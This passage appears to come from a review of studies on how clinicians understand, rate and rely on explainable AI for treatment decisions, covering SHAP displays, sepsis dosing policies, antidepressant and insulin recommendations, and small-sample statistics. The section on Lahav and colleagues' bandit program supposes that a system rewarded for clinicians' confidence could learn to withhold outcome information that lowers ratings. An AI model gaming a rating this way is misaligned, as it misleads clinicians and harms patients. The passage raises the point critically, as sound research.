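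Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations of AI lead people to overestimate how well they understand a model. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 online workers explored a model's predictions through SHAP scores, the format that Pavia's doctors liked best. None had a technical background. They saw explanations of individual predictions and had to work out for themselves how the model behaved overall. They rated their understanding lower after the researchers tested it.

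A hard test can lower the confidence of someone who understands a rule perfectly well, so a lower rating afterwards does not by itself prove that the first one was wrong. But people in the restaurant experiment described earlier also rated their understanding lower after a test. As a precaution, researchers who can collect only ratings could ask participants to apply the rule to a few patients before rating it, as Silva and colleagues did with the cart and pole.

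Ratings can also rise when text is added to an explanation. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 online participants seven charts explaining AI predictions, including a SHAP display of one patient's risk of death. Participants saw each chart once on its own and once with a description written by a language model. With the description, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Ratings rose most among participants who had seen the fewest such charts before.

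The texts explained how to read each chart, so they may have taught participants something, but the researchers did not test this. They acknowledge that they could not measure participants' mental models objectively, and they describe the result as a gain in perceived understanding.

The texts also contained material that could raise ratings without teaching anyone how the model worked. The language model had instructions to mention accuracy improvements where it had the figures. In the text about a faulty circuit board, for example, it wrote that heat maps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain how the system finds a fault.

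Truss and colleagues estimate that 0.24 points of the gain in trust, nearly all of it, was associated with the gain in perceived understanding. They did not manipulate perceived understanding separately, so the association may not be causal. If people do trust a model because they feel they understand it, a mistaken feeling of understanding will produce unwarranted trust.

### A program that learns to raise the rating

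The danger is greater if developers use ratings as a target. In *What is Interpretable?* (2018), Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar built a program to find out which information would make clinicians most confident in a neural network that predicted whether patients with heart failure would die within a year. They trained the network on 30,389 patients. Van der Schaar later worked on both of the brain-scan studies.

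Lahav and colleagues started from the reasonable complaint that developers were assuming linear models and decision trees are interpretable without testing this on the people who would use them. They also counted trust as part of interpretability, arguing that a model clinicians understand is of little use if they do not trust it.

In the first part of the experiment, every clinician saw a description of the data and the network's accuracy. The program could add any, all or none of three items, which were an account of how the researchers had trained the network, linear approximations of it, and decision trees that approximated it. This gave eight possible sequences of information. The second part concerned four individual patients and had six sequences. After a sequence, the clinician rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

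The program treated each sequence like a slot machine with an unknown payout, where the payout was the clinician's rating. It used a standard method called UCB1, which picks the sequence with the highest value of

x̄ + √(2 ln n / m).

Here x̄ is the sequence's average rating, m is the number of ratings it has received, and n is the total number of ratings for all sequences. The second term is a bonus for sequences that few people have rated. It shrinks as ratings accumulate, so the program explores at first and later settles on the sequence with the best ratings.

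Fourteen clinicians took part, far too few for the program's choices to settle. If each rated one sequence in the first part, a typical sequence had two ratings, and its bonus was √(2 × ln 14 / 2), or about 1.6, which is larger than the range of the ratings. In the second part, 14 clinicians with four patients each would give 56 ratings, or about nine per sequence, and the bonus would still be 0.95. The program's choices therefore depended mainly on how seldom it had tried each sequence. Lahav and colleagues write that they need more participants for statistically significant results.

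With that caution, the doctors' average ratings differed from the predictions of thirty machine learning experts, who had guessed how confident an average doctor would be after each sequence. The experts expected confidence to be highest after the sequence that included everything except the account of the training, but doctors rated four others higher. Doctors also rated the longest sequence lower than some shorter ones. They found the linear approximations the least useful of the general information, and valued the account of the training more than the experts expected.

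For individual patients, letting doctors change a characteristic and watch the predicted risk change seemed to increase their confidence considerably. Telling them whether the patient had survived added little, although the experts had predicted the opposite. Doctors' trust in a model should depend more on whether its predictions came true than on whether they can change the inputs and see the prediction move.

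The network was the same in every sequence, so differences in confidence came from the presentation. The program received its reward for clinicians' confidence whether or not they had good grounds for it. If clinicians lost confidence after seeing patients for whom the network had been wrong, the program could in principle learn to withhold useful information by no longer showing outcomes. The formula would not penalize this, because the experiment did not test understanding or include a decision that could turn out well or badly.

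Lahav and colleagues' method would work equally well with a different reward. The researchers could reward the program when a clinician correctly predicts the network's output, or when the clinician accepts a correct prediction from the network or rejects a wrong one. The second reward would be safer, because success at predicting a model's output carried over poorly to decisions in the experiment on meals. It would also require cases with known answers and much more of each clinician's time.

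### The case for ratings

Researchers who rely on ratings can reply that a rule helps nobody if clinicians refuse to use it. A doctor who finds a rule opaque may ignore it, even if other people score well on a test of understanding it. On this view, ratings measure how opaque a rule seems to clinicians, which such a test misses.

*Oncologists contend with AI-generated treatment options*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 84.8% of 204 surveyed oncologists said oncologists needed to be able to explain the AI models used in clinical decisions. Their answers express a principle, but don't show what they would do with an accurate but opaque system. Doctors routinely prescribe paracetamol, for example, even though pharmacologists still argue about how it relieves pain.

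The sore-throat study offers some evidence about behaviour. Clinicians said they trusted the AI less than the Centor score, and they asked for a confirmatory in-person test more often when using it. Remote diagnosis is largely meant to avoid such visits, so low trust made the AI less useful, though it may also have been sensible caution about a new system. The pneumonia researchers went further and decided not to use an accurate neural network on patients because they could not interpret it.

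Other evidence suggests that explanations are not enough to change what clinicians do. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in a working emergency department, where 45 physicians received an AI's readings of chest X-rays, along with heat maps. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In the HIV survey, too, practitioners who found the rule clear were not always willing to use it.

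Low ratings, such as those for the linear score in the HIV survey, are more informative than high ones because they show developers a problem that could keep people from using the system. High ratings remove that worry, but they don't show that anyone can use the rule correctly.

When asked what they would do if an AI chose a different treatment from their own, 36.8% of the oncologists said they would present both options and let the patient decide, which was the most common answer. A doctor who does this will have to explain why the system disagrees, and one who mistakenly believes they understand the system may confidently give the patient the wrong reason.

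## Treatment decisions made with learned recommendations

Doctors may call a recommendation useful even though it didn't change what they prescribed, or call it useless after moving their dose towards it. To measure its effect on treatment, researchers have to compare doctors' decisions with and without it. They have done this for antidepressants, insulin, and the fluids and drugs that maintain blood pressure in sepsis.

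### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Doctors can go wrong with advice in two ways. One is over-reliance. The other is under-reliance, which means rejecting a correct recommendation when one could have recognised that it was correct. Suppose a program gives the doctors at one hospital 100 recommendations, 80 good and 20 bad:

| | Doctors follow it | Doctors reject it |
|---|---|---|
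| Good advice | 60 | 20 |
| Bad advice | 10 | 10 |

These doctors agree with the program 70% of the time. Agreement is also 70% at two other hospitals. Doctors at the first of these follow 70 good recommendations and no bad ones. Doctors at the other follow 50 good recommendations and all 20 bad ones, so 20 of their patients are treated on bad advice.

Agreement also does not prove that the advice influenced the doctors' decisions. In Pavia, for instance, nobody had recorded what the doctors would have decided alone. To measure both failures, researchers need to know which recommendations are wrong and what doctors do without them.

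### Cases with known right answers

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) met both conditions in an online experiment on antidepressants. The participants were 220 US clinicians who prescribe these drugs, 195 of them in psychiatry. Doctors still choose antidepressants largely by trial and error, and only about 42% to 53% of patients respond, according to *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (2026).

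Five experts first rated 24 drugs for each of five invented patients, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst. A participant's score for a case was the rating the experts most often gave to the drug the participant chose. Each participant judged 17 cases, five without advice and 12 with it. In eight of the 12, the top recommendation was a drug the experts rated best. In the other four, it was one they rated worst, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Four more drugs, all reasonable, appeared below the top recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves to control the errors, and labelled each as coming from a different model.

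Some recommendations had no explanation, and the others had one of three kinds. A placebo explanation was only a statement that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. An attribution explanation listed four aspects of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction. A rule-based explanation gave prescribing rules of thumb, such as preferring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. Participants also rated the helpfulness of each recommendation from 1 to 5.

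| Explanation | Score, correct advice | Score, wrong advice | Usefulness, correct advice | Usefulness, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 3.45 | 3.38 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| Attribution | 0.397 | 0.262 | 3.54 | 3.48 |
| Rule-based | 0.390 | 0.327 | 3.54 | 3.36 |

Participants scored 0.357 on average without a recommendation. Correct recommendations raised the average to 0.384, which was not a significant improvement, and wrong ones lowered it to 0.299, a significant drop (p = .0018). Overall, participants averaged 0.356 with recommendations, almost exactly what they scored alone. Always taking the top recommendation would have scored 0.667.

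The unchanged average hides both failures. Correct advice moved participants only 4% of the way to a score of 1, which they would have reached by always following it, and wrong advice moved them 16% of the way to the score of 0 that always following it would have given. Under-reliance was severe. The average score with correct advice was 0.384, which is possible only if at least 23% of those choices were drugs that the experts rated worst, even though five reasonable drugs were on the screen.

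Wrong advice lowered scores most when it came with an attribution explanation, and Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make over-reliance worse. The evidence for this is thin, because they report no significant difference between attribution and the other explanation types, or between attribution and no explanation. Attribution was, however, the only type that brought scores significantly below those without advice.

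Participants rated wrong advice as slightly less useful than correct advice (3.40 against 3.52), so they had some sense of the advice's quality. The type of explanation made no significant difference to the ratings. Among the four versions of wrong advice, the one with the attribution explanation had both the lowest score and the highest usefulness rating.

The ratings were an even poorer guide to who followed the advice. Participants who were more familiar with machine learning tended to rate the recommendations more useful, but those who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% among those with no familiarity. Someone picking at random from 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants through social media over two days and gave each a $20 gift card, so some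 may have clicked through carelessly, ticking high numbers on every scale. Careless clicking would produce the same pattern and help explain why the scores were so low.

A larger experiment on diagnosis, the chest X-ray study described earlier, gives firmer evidence of over-reliance. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to see an AI's predictions with or without heat maps. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on two cases without AI. The biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps (95% interval 7.2 to 15.5) and by 9.1 points with them.

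The heat maps therefore recovered an estimated 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Even this sample was too small to tell whether they made the harm slightly worse or undid more than half of it. The Hospitalist reports that everyone saw the two cases without AI first, so practice could have improved the later answers and made the harm look smaller than it was.

In both experiments, wrong advice did more harm than correct advice did good. Without heat maps, Jabbour and colleagues' standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points. With a gain that small, the harm would cancel the benefit if one prediction in five came from a biased model and the rest from the standard one.

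### A learned policy for sepsis

Doctors usually treat sepsis with intravenous fluids first and add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, if fluids are not enough. Nobody knows the best dose of either for a particular patient, and *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the balance between the two as still under debate.

The best-known attempt to learn a dosing policy is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. They divided the records of 17,083 intensive care patients into four-hour blocks and used a clustering program to sort the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients. The system can recommend 25 treatments, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. For each group, it estimates how well patients did after each treatment, counting survival to 90 days as a gain and death as a loss. The estimate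 also reflects later blocks, so a treatment is rated higher if it moves patients into a healthier group. The system recommends the treatment with the highest estimate.

The resulting policy is a table of 750 rows, small enough to print, but each row stands for a cluster of patients defined by more than 40 measurements. A doctor could not find the right row by hand or see why the policy recommends a particular dose, so any explanation has to be post-hoc.

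In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the system from newer records. They describe a common criticism that its recommendations often conflict with doctors' understanding of sepsis, possibly because of bias in how researchers estimate a policy's value from past records.

Some doses are clearly dangerous even when the best dose is unknown. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and earlier research to define four kinds of unsafe decision. They then counted how often doctors had made such decisions in similar situations. Pressures in the table are in mm Hg. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

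| Patient | Unsafe decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 53.7% |
| Mean blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | 2.5% |
| Mean blood pressure up to 55, central venous pressure up to 5 | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Mean blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, over 10 L of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid dose (over 240 mL per hour) | 37.4% |

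Doctors made one of these unsafe decisions in 21,489 of 984,269 recorded blocks. The original AI Clinician would have done so in 20,079. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, which reduced the number to 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors made.

Two of the figures for doctors are above 50%, so either doctors often leave dangerously low blood pressure untreated or the definitions include some reasonable decisions. Festor and colleagues found that untreated patients were less ill in other respects, and suggested that doctors may have knowingly tolerated the low pressure. Whether following a recommendation to leave low pressure untreated counts as over-reliance depends on where researchers set the thresholds in these definitions.

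They also estimated a policy value of 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the retrained version and 0 for the doctors. If the scale runs from −100 to 100, as in Sivaraman and colleagues' version, the estimate of 99.5 is as hard to believe as the one described earlier for random sepsis doses.

### How far doctors follow the AI Clinician

These comparisons come from past records, and no doctor saw the recommendations. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, showed the AI Clinician's doses to 86 intensive care doctors. For each patient, the doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. They saw either the patient's data alone, or the data together with the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's dose, or the AI's dose with an explanation. Different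 doctors saw the same patient in different conditions, which let the researchers estimate how far each kind of information shifted the dose:

| Information added | Shift in fluid (mL/h) | Shift in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Seeing the AI's advice had a significant effect on the doses doctors chose, with or without an explanation, while seeing other doctors' doses did not. The explanation made little difference. The study measured changes in either direction, so the effect doesn't by itself show that doctors moved towards the AI's dose. The researchers also couldn't separate over-reliance from under-reliance, because nobody knew which doses were right.

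Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely. Doctors' general attitudes to AI did not predict how closely they followed its advice either.

The kind of explanation may have limited its influence. It listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for their group. This shows why the program put the patient in that group, but not why patients in the group should get more fluid. Some doctors commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense as reasons for the dose. A better explanation might have influenced doctors more, but that would help only if the recommended dose was good.

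Sivaraman and colleagues used a similar explanation in a study of 24 intensive care clinicians, who thought aloud as they chose treatments for four patients from past records. The clinicians decided the first case without AI. For the second they saw a written recommendation, for the third they also saw a chart of the measurements that had determined the patient's group, and for the fourth they saw a ranking of five possible treatments instead of that chart. The researchers randomised which patient came with which display. They chose moments when the AI disagreed with what most doctors had done for similar patients.

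Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw the chart than when they saw the written recommendation alone, but the chart had no comparable effect on their decisions. They chose the same combination of changes as the AI about 42% of the time under all three displays, compared with 33% when they had not seen its advice. Each display covered only 24 decisions, so the study could have missed a moderate effect on decisions. Everyone also saw the displays in the same order, so growing familiarity could explain some of the higher ratings.

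The recordings showed that many clinicians neither accepted nor rejected a recommendation as a whole:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Response to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It never affected their decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | They accepted some parts and changed or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | They followed it completely or not at all |
| Trust | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

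One negotiator, for example, didn't object to a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. The AI Clinician rates combinations of treatments, so a doctor who accepts the vasopressor but changes the recommended fluid dose is giving a different combination, which the system rated lower, though perhaps only slightly. Published estimates of the policy's value assume that doctors follow it in full, so they don't apply to these mixed decisions.

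Usefulness ratings distinguished the clinicians who used the advice from most of those who did not. On average, negotiators rated the AI 4.6 out of 7, and the other participants rated it 2.8. A rating may therefore indicate whether a person is willing to use advice, but a higher rating for a new display doesn't mean that decisions have changed.

Clinicians had good reasons for some refusals. Eleven said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs, which the AI could not use. The AI's middle fluid dose was 75 mL over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". The dose was so small because the AI's dose levels came from past doses, and patients received little fluid in most four-hour blocks.

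Clinicians may have been wrong to reject other recommendations. Eight expected the AI to match the guidelines, which recommend fluids before vasopressors. But some research suggests that early vasopressors help, so a learned policy might recommend them for good reason. Clinicians who judge advice by its plausibility can reject a better treatment, as with beta-blockers for heart failure. Sivaraman and colleagues could not tell whether this happened, because nobody knew the best treatment for these four patients.

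### Unsafe doses at a simulated bedside

Researchers can measure over-reliance on AI in sepsis treatment by showing physicians recommended doses that almost any specialist would call dangerous. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, using a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 physicians treated six patients with sepsis. They prescribed doses, saw an AI recommendation and then prescribed again. They also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

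The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Four of the six were safe and two were unsafe, with far too much or too little of at least one treatment. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Would not stop it | Would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe advice | 108 | 44 |
| Unsafe advice | 13 | 63 |

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% figure for unsafe recommendations in the study's abstract also counts physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion instead of stopping the recommendation. A senior colleague would probably have rejected such a dose, but the experiment did not include that consultation.

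The 13 unsafe doses that physicians would not have stopped are concerning because the errors were extreme. Subtler errors would probably get past more physicians. The 44 refusals of safe advice are harder to interpret because a dose can be safe without being the best one, so some physicians may have had a good reason to refuse it.

Physicians who reject a dose may still move towards it. Festor and colleagues measured this as

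(final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose).

A physician who first chooses 100 mL per hour, sees advice to give 300 and settles on 150 has moved a quarter of the way towards the advice. This proportion did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Unsafe doses were usually further from the physician's first choice, so a similar proportion meant a larger change. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, but fluid doses shifted more after safe advice. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, so the availability of a senior colleague could be important.

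In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse also made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, decided to stop the unsafe dose but then let it go ahead.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to record where physicians looked when a screen showed an AI's advice and four explanations of it. Among the 19 physicians with usable recordings, their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, mostly because they looked more at the recommendation itself. The averages for the explanations were 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference was not significant, but the researchers acknowledge that they had too few participants to rule out a real one.

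Looking harder at the explanations might not have helped physicians recognise unsafe doses, because each patient's explanations were identical whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. The experiment therefore cannot show what physicians would do with an explanation that exposed an error. Physicians also looked no more at the patient's chart or monitor after unsafe advice than after safe advice, perhaps because an extreme dose is obvious without further checking.

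Physicians rated the explanations highly, averaging 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of the four types of explanation did not correlate with how often they looked at each. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) likewise argues that ratings of trust and usefulness cannot show whether people went back to the original evidence. Gaze is also an imperfect measure, since a simple chart takes fewer glances to understand than a paragraph of text.

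### Newer evidence and a trial of insulin doses

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluids as retrospective. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), five clinicians were sceptical about using AI for the first fluids in a simple case but more open to its advice on later fluids and vasopressors. These were opinions about a written case, so they don't replace the prescribing experiments. Unlike the earlier sepsis studies, the 2025 simulation measured how often doctors stop advice that specialists consider dangerous.

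In medical imaging, Ud Din and colleagues found a similar gap between perceptions and decisions. Attribution explanations often improved clinicians' perceptions of an AI, but the explanations' effect on decisions was less clear. Some studies of other types of explanation, such as those that show similar cases, found improvements in both.

One recent experiment on treatment had more encouraging results. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 cases. The clinicians did this first alone, then with the dose recommended by a neural network, and finally with both the dose and an explanation. At least a week passed between rounds. The researchers measured errors against doses chosen by three specialists:

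| | Alone | With AI dose | With AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1–10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Clinicians were significantly more accurate with the explained advice than they had been alone. The change from adding the explanation to the advice, from 1.01 to 0.89, was not significant. Some of the gain could be due to practice, because everyone saw the same cases and went through the conditions in the same order. Confidence was a poor guide to the benefit, because it rose among both junior and senior clinicians but only the juniors became significantly more accurate.

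The explanations scored pairs of characteristics as well as single ones. The pair scores would let a doctor tell apart the two invented models of deterioration described earlier, which had identical SHAP scores. The combination of fast heart rate and fast breathing would score +80 in the model that requires both signs and −80 in the model that requires only one.

He and colleagues also constrained the explanations to agree with medical knowledge, so that, for instance, a fall in blood glucose could not count as a reason for more insulin. The explanation's top ten factors then included 80.6% of the factors the specialists considered most important, up from 58.6%. But the constraints changed only the explanation, not the network that recommended the dose. If the network had learned to raise insulin when glucose fell, the constrained explanation could hide that error from the doctor. The higher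 figure therefore measures the explanation's plausibility, and its fidelity to the network could have fallen.

In ten further cases, He and colleagues replaced the explanations with nonsense by shuffling the characteristics and their scores. The benefit of the AI's advice shrank and sometimes became a loss, especially for junior clinicians. This suggests that clinicians responded to the content of the explanations, not just their presence. However, the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the decline may simply mean that clinicians became less sure of the dose, which would be a reasonable response to a nonsensical explanation.

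## How the study designs compare

The insulin study measured errors in units of insulin, while the HIV survey recorded ratings from 0 to 10. We cannot combine these results, but we can compare what each study could detect.

In the table, a study has right answers if the researchers could mark participants' answers or decisions as correct. "Blinded" means participants did not know which method was the researchers' own. A dash means blinding was not an issue or the answer is unknown.

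| Study | Participants | What they saw | Blinded | Comparison | Right answers | Wrong advice | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 10 practitioners | Whole rule | No | Score, tree | No | No | None |
| Brain scans, triangle | 9 clinicians | One patient's history, then whole policy | Yes | Tables | No | No | None |
| Brain scans, tree | 5 physicians | Whole policy | Yes | Triangle, neural network | No | No | None |
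| Dementia lists | 2 neurologists | Whole rule | One of the two | Lists with and without constraints | No | Lists with backward conditions | None |
| Ventilation | 4 physicians | One patient | No | Sentence, tree | One easy question, answered as a group | No | None |
| Ward alarms | 39 clinicians | One patient at a time | – | Three explanations | No | No | Ranked signs of risk |
| COVID-19 admission | 10 doctors | One patient at a time | – | Three explanations | Hospital's decision | 5 of 10 | Agreed or disagreed |
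| Antidepressants | 220 clinicians | One patient at a time | – | No advice; advice with and without explanations | Experts' ratings | 4 of 12 | Chose a drug |
| Chest X-rays | 457 clinicians | One patient at a time | – | No AI; AI with or without heat maps | Correct diagnosis | Biased models | Chose a diagnosis |
| Sepsis, effect of advice | 86 doctors | One patient at a time | – | No advice; other doctors' doses; AI's dose with and without explanation | No | Unknown | Chose doses |
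| Sepsis, thinking aloud | 24 clinicians | One patient at a time | – | No advice; three displays | No | Unknown | Chose treatments |
| Sepsis, simulated ward | 38 physicians | One patient at a time | – | Safe and unsafe advice | Safe or unsafe | 2 of 6 | Chose doses |
| Insulin | 8 clinicians | One patient at a time | – | No advice; AI's dose with and without explanation | Specialists' doses | None planted | Chose doses |

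None of these decisions affected a patient's care. The clinicians were judging invented cases, past cases or a mannequin.

### Nobody tested clinicians on a whole rule

The four studies that showed clinicians a whole rule or policy did not include questions with right answers. The studies that did include such questions showed clinicians one patient at a time. None of the 13 studies therefore tested whether clinicians understand how a learned rule treats different patients, although that understanding is the main advantage of being able to read the whole rule.

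The four whole-rule studies also involved very few clinicians, at most 26 in total, and fewer if anyone took part in both brain-scan surveys. *POETREE* follows the survey procedure of *Explaining by Imitating* so that their methods can be compared fairly. This is sensible, but it meant the second survey didn't test understanding either.

Whole rules are rare in healthcare studies more generally. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies in which people judged explanations from working AI models. In 69, participants saw only explanations of individual predictions. Four studies explained only the model as a whole, and nine did both. Rules of any kind appeared in ten of the 82 studies.

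A study with few participants can still include a test. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) had only five participants, ranging from medical students to practising clinicians. They used a chatbot and a dashboard to explore the same decision tree for heart disease, and the researchers recorded their ratings and their accuracy on set tasks. Both interfaces offered the same explanation methods, so a difference between them could not come from the methods. Five people are too few to establish which interface is better, but their answers can show where each one causes mistakes.

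### Results that depend on the design

All four studies that planted wrong advice for individual patients found that some clinicians followed it. The other studies could not have measured such over-reliance, so their lack of evidence for it is not reassuring. The dementia study is a partial exception, because the neurologists could reject lists with backward conditions and generally did, but they were reviewing rules, not using them on patients.

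The choice of comparison also affects how helpful an explanation appears. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded tumours on 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map explaining it. If the researchers had compared only the first and last figures, they could have credited the explanation with the full 6-point gain. The heat map added 0.8 points, which was not significant, and 31% of the changes of mind it prompted were mistakes.

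Trees did well when clinicians compared whole policies, and feature scores did well when clinicians compared explanations for single patients. A developer could therefore choose a task that favours their method, either deliberately or by accident.

### How often studies report good results

A favourable rating means less if most studies report one. The review of 51 medical imaging studies by Ud Din and colleagues gives an idea of how common they are. The table covers studies that measured each outcome explicitly:

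| Outcome | Studies | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Safety | 6 | 2 (33%) |

Good ratings can be common and still be weak evidence that clinicians can use a display. Suppose that clinicians could correctly use half of all displays, and that they gave good ratings to 90% of the displays they could use and 60% of those they could not (both invented figures). Then 75% of displays would get good ratings, close to the 76% success rate in the review. A good rating would raise the probability that clinicians could use a display only from 50% to 60%, while a bad one would lower it to 20%.

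The safety figure is alarming but uncertain, because the exact 95% interval for two successes out of six runs from 4% to 78%. The true rate could be as high as the rate for understandability. Both successful studies used designs meant to prevent over-reliance. One showed clinicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar past cases. One of the two studies with negative results was the COVID-19 study in Pavia. The review mistakenly reports that study's overall agreement of 86% as the rate of agreement with wrong predictions.

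The typical study was small, and the review gives a median of 10 clinicians and a range of 1 to 118. The upper end is misleading because the review describes the 118 participants in the largest study as non-experts. Without them, the review's total falls from 861 clinicians to 743.

Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and 8 at low risk. These counts add up to 52, one more than the number of studies. They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. By this rule, both brain-scan surveys and the dementia study would be at high risk however well they were run, while the HIV survey could be at moderate risk.

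The email that Tschernutter and colleagues sent to practitioners praised the new system, which biased the responses. Sending it to 1,000 practitioners would have made the results more precise, but it would not have removed this bias.

The review's percentages may not apply to treatment rules. The review excludes explanations of structured clinical data such as health records, although it includes the Pavia study, whose displays listed patient characteristics. Most of its studies used heat maps or other attribution explanations of images. The review is better evidence about how researchers run clinician studies than about how clinicians would respond to a printed rule.

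### What researchers ask about understanding

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues collected the wording of questions from the studies they reviewed. Thirty-three studies measured understanding, usually by asking people how well they understood. Only two used questionnaires to test how participants thought the model worked.

The questions also covered different things. The examples below come from the review, with the type of answer added:

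| What the question covers | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading | "The barplot with feature contribution is easy to interpret" | Agreement |
| The explanation | Which three factors most influenced the diagnosis? | Right or wrong |
| One prediction | "I understand how the AI system made the above assessment" | Agreement |
| Other patients | "I understand how the model would behave for another patient" | Agreement |
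| The model's weaknesses | Does the user know when and why it may be wrong? | Agreement |

A clinician could agree with the first statement and disagree with the last two, and reporting all of these answers as "understanding" hides that difference. In one study of cancer diagnosis, experts could read a chart and pick out the main factors, but the researchers concluded that the experts still did not understand how the model worked.

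Even the reviewers found the categories hard to separate. They counted the statement about the bar plot as a measure of both understanding and mental effort. The statement is about whether something is easy, but people can misunderstand a chart that they find easy to read.

For a treatment rule, researchers can replace the statement about another patient with a forward prediction question. Reusing questions from earlier studies would also help, since Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that researchers almost never did so.

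### What small samples can show

All five clinicians in the second brain-scan survey ranked the tree first. Even if they were a random sample, the exact 95% interval for the true share p of clinicians who would do so extends down to 48%. This lower end is the value of p at which the chance of five out of five, p⁵, equals 0.025. For nine out of nine, the lower end is 66%.

Small samples can also miss real differences. Suppose that 75% of clinicians prefer a tree to a new kind of rule. With ten clinicians, a two-sided sign test at the usual 5% level is significant only if at least nine choose the same format, which would happen 24% of the time. With 30 clinicians, the test would detect the preference about 80% of the time. A ten-person survey that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that two formats are equally good.

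Safety claims usually need more evidence because the acceptable failure rate is low. Suppose that clinicians follow wrong advice with probability q. The chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of q that makes this chance 5%, and it is approximately

3 / n.

If ten tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 26% by the exact formula, or 30% by the approximation. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes about 60 tests with no failures. If one clinician follows the wrong advice, it takes 93 tests, and if two do, it takes 124.

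The errors in these tests must also resemble those clinicians would meet in practice. Sixty refusals of a dose ten times too high would be little evidence of how clinicians would respond to a dose 30% too high.

### Ten answers from one clinician

Showing ten cases to each of six clinicians does not give 60 independent tests, because a clinician who overlooks one error may tend to overlook others. Two of the ten doctors in Pavia, for instance, agreed with every prediction they saw.

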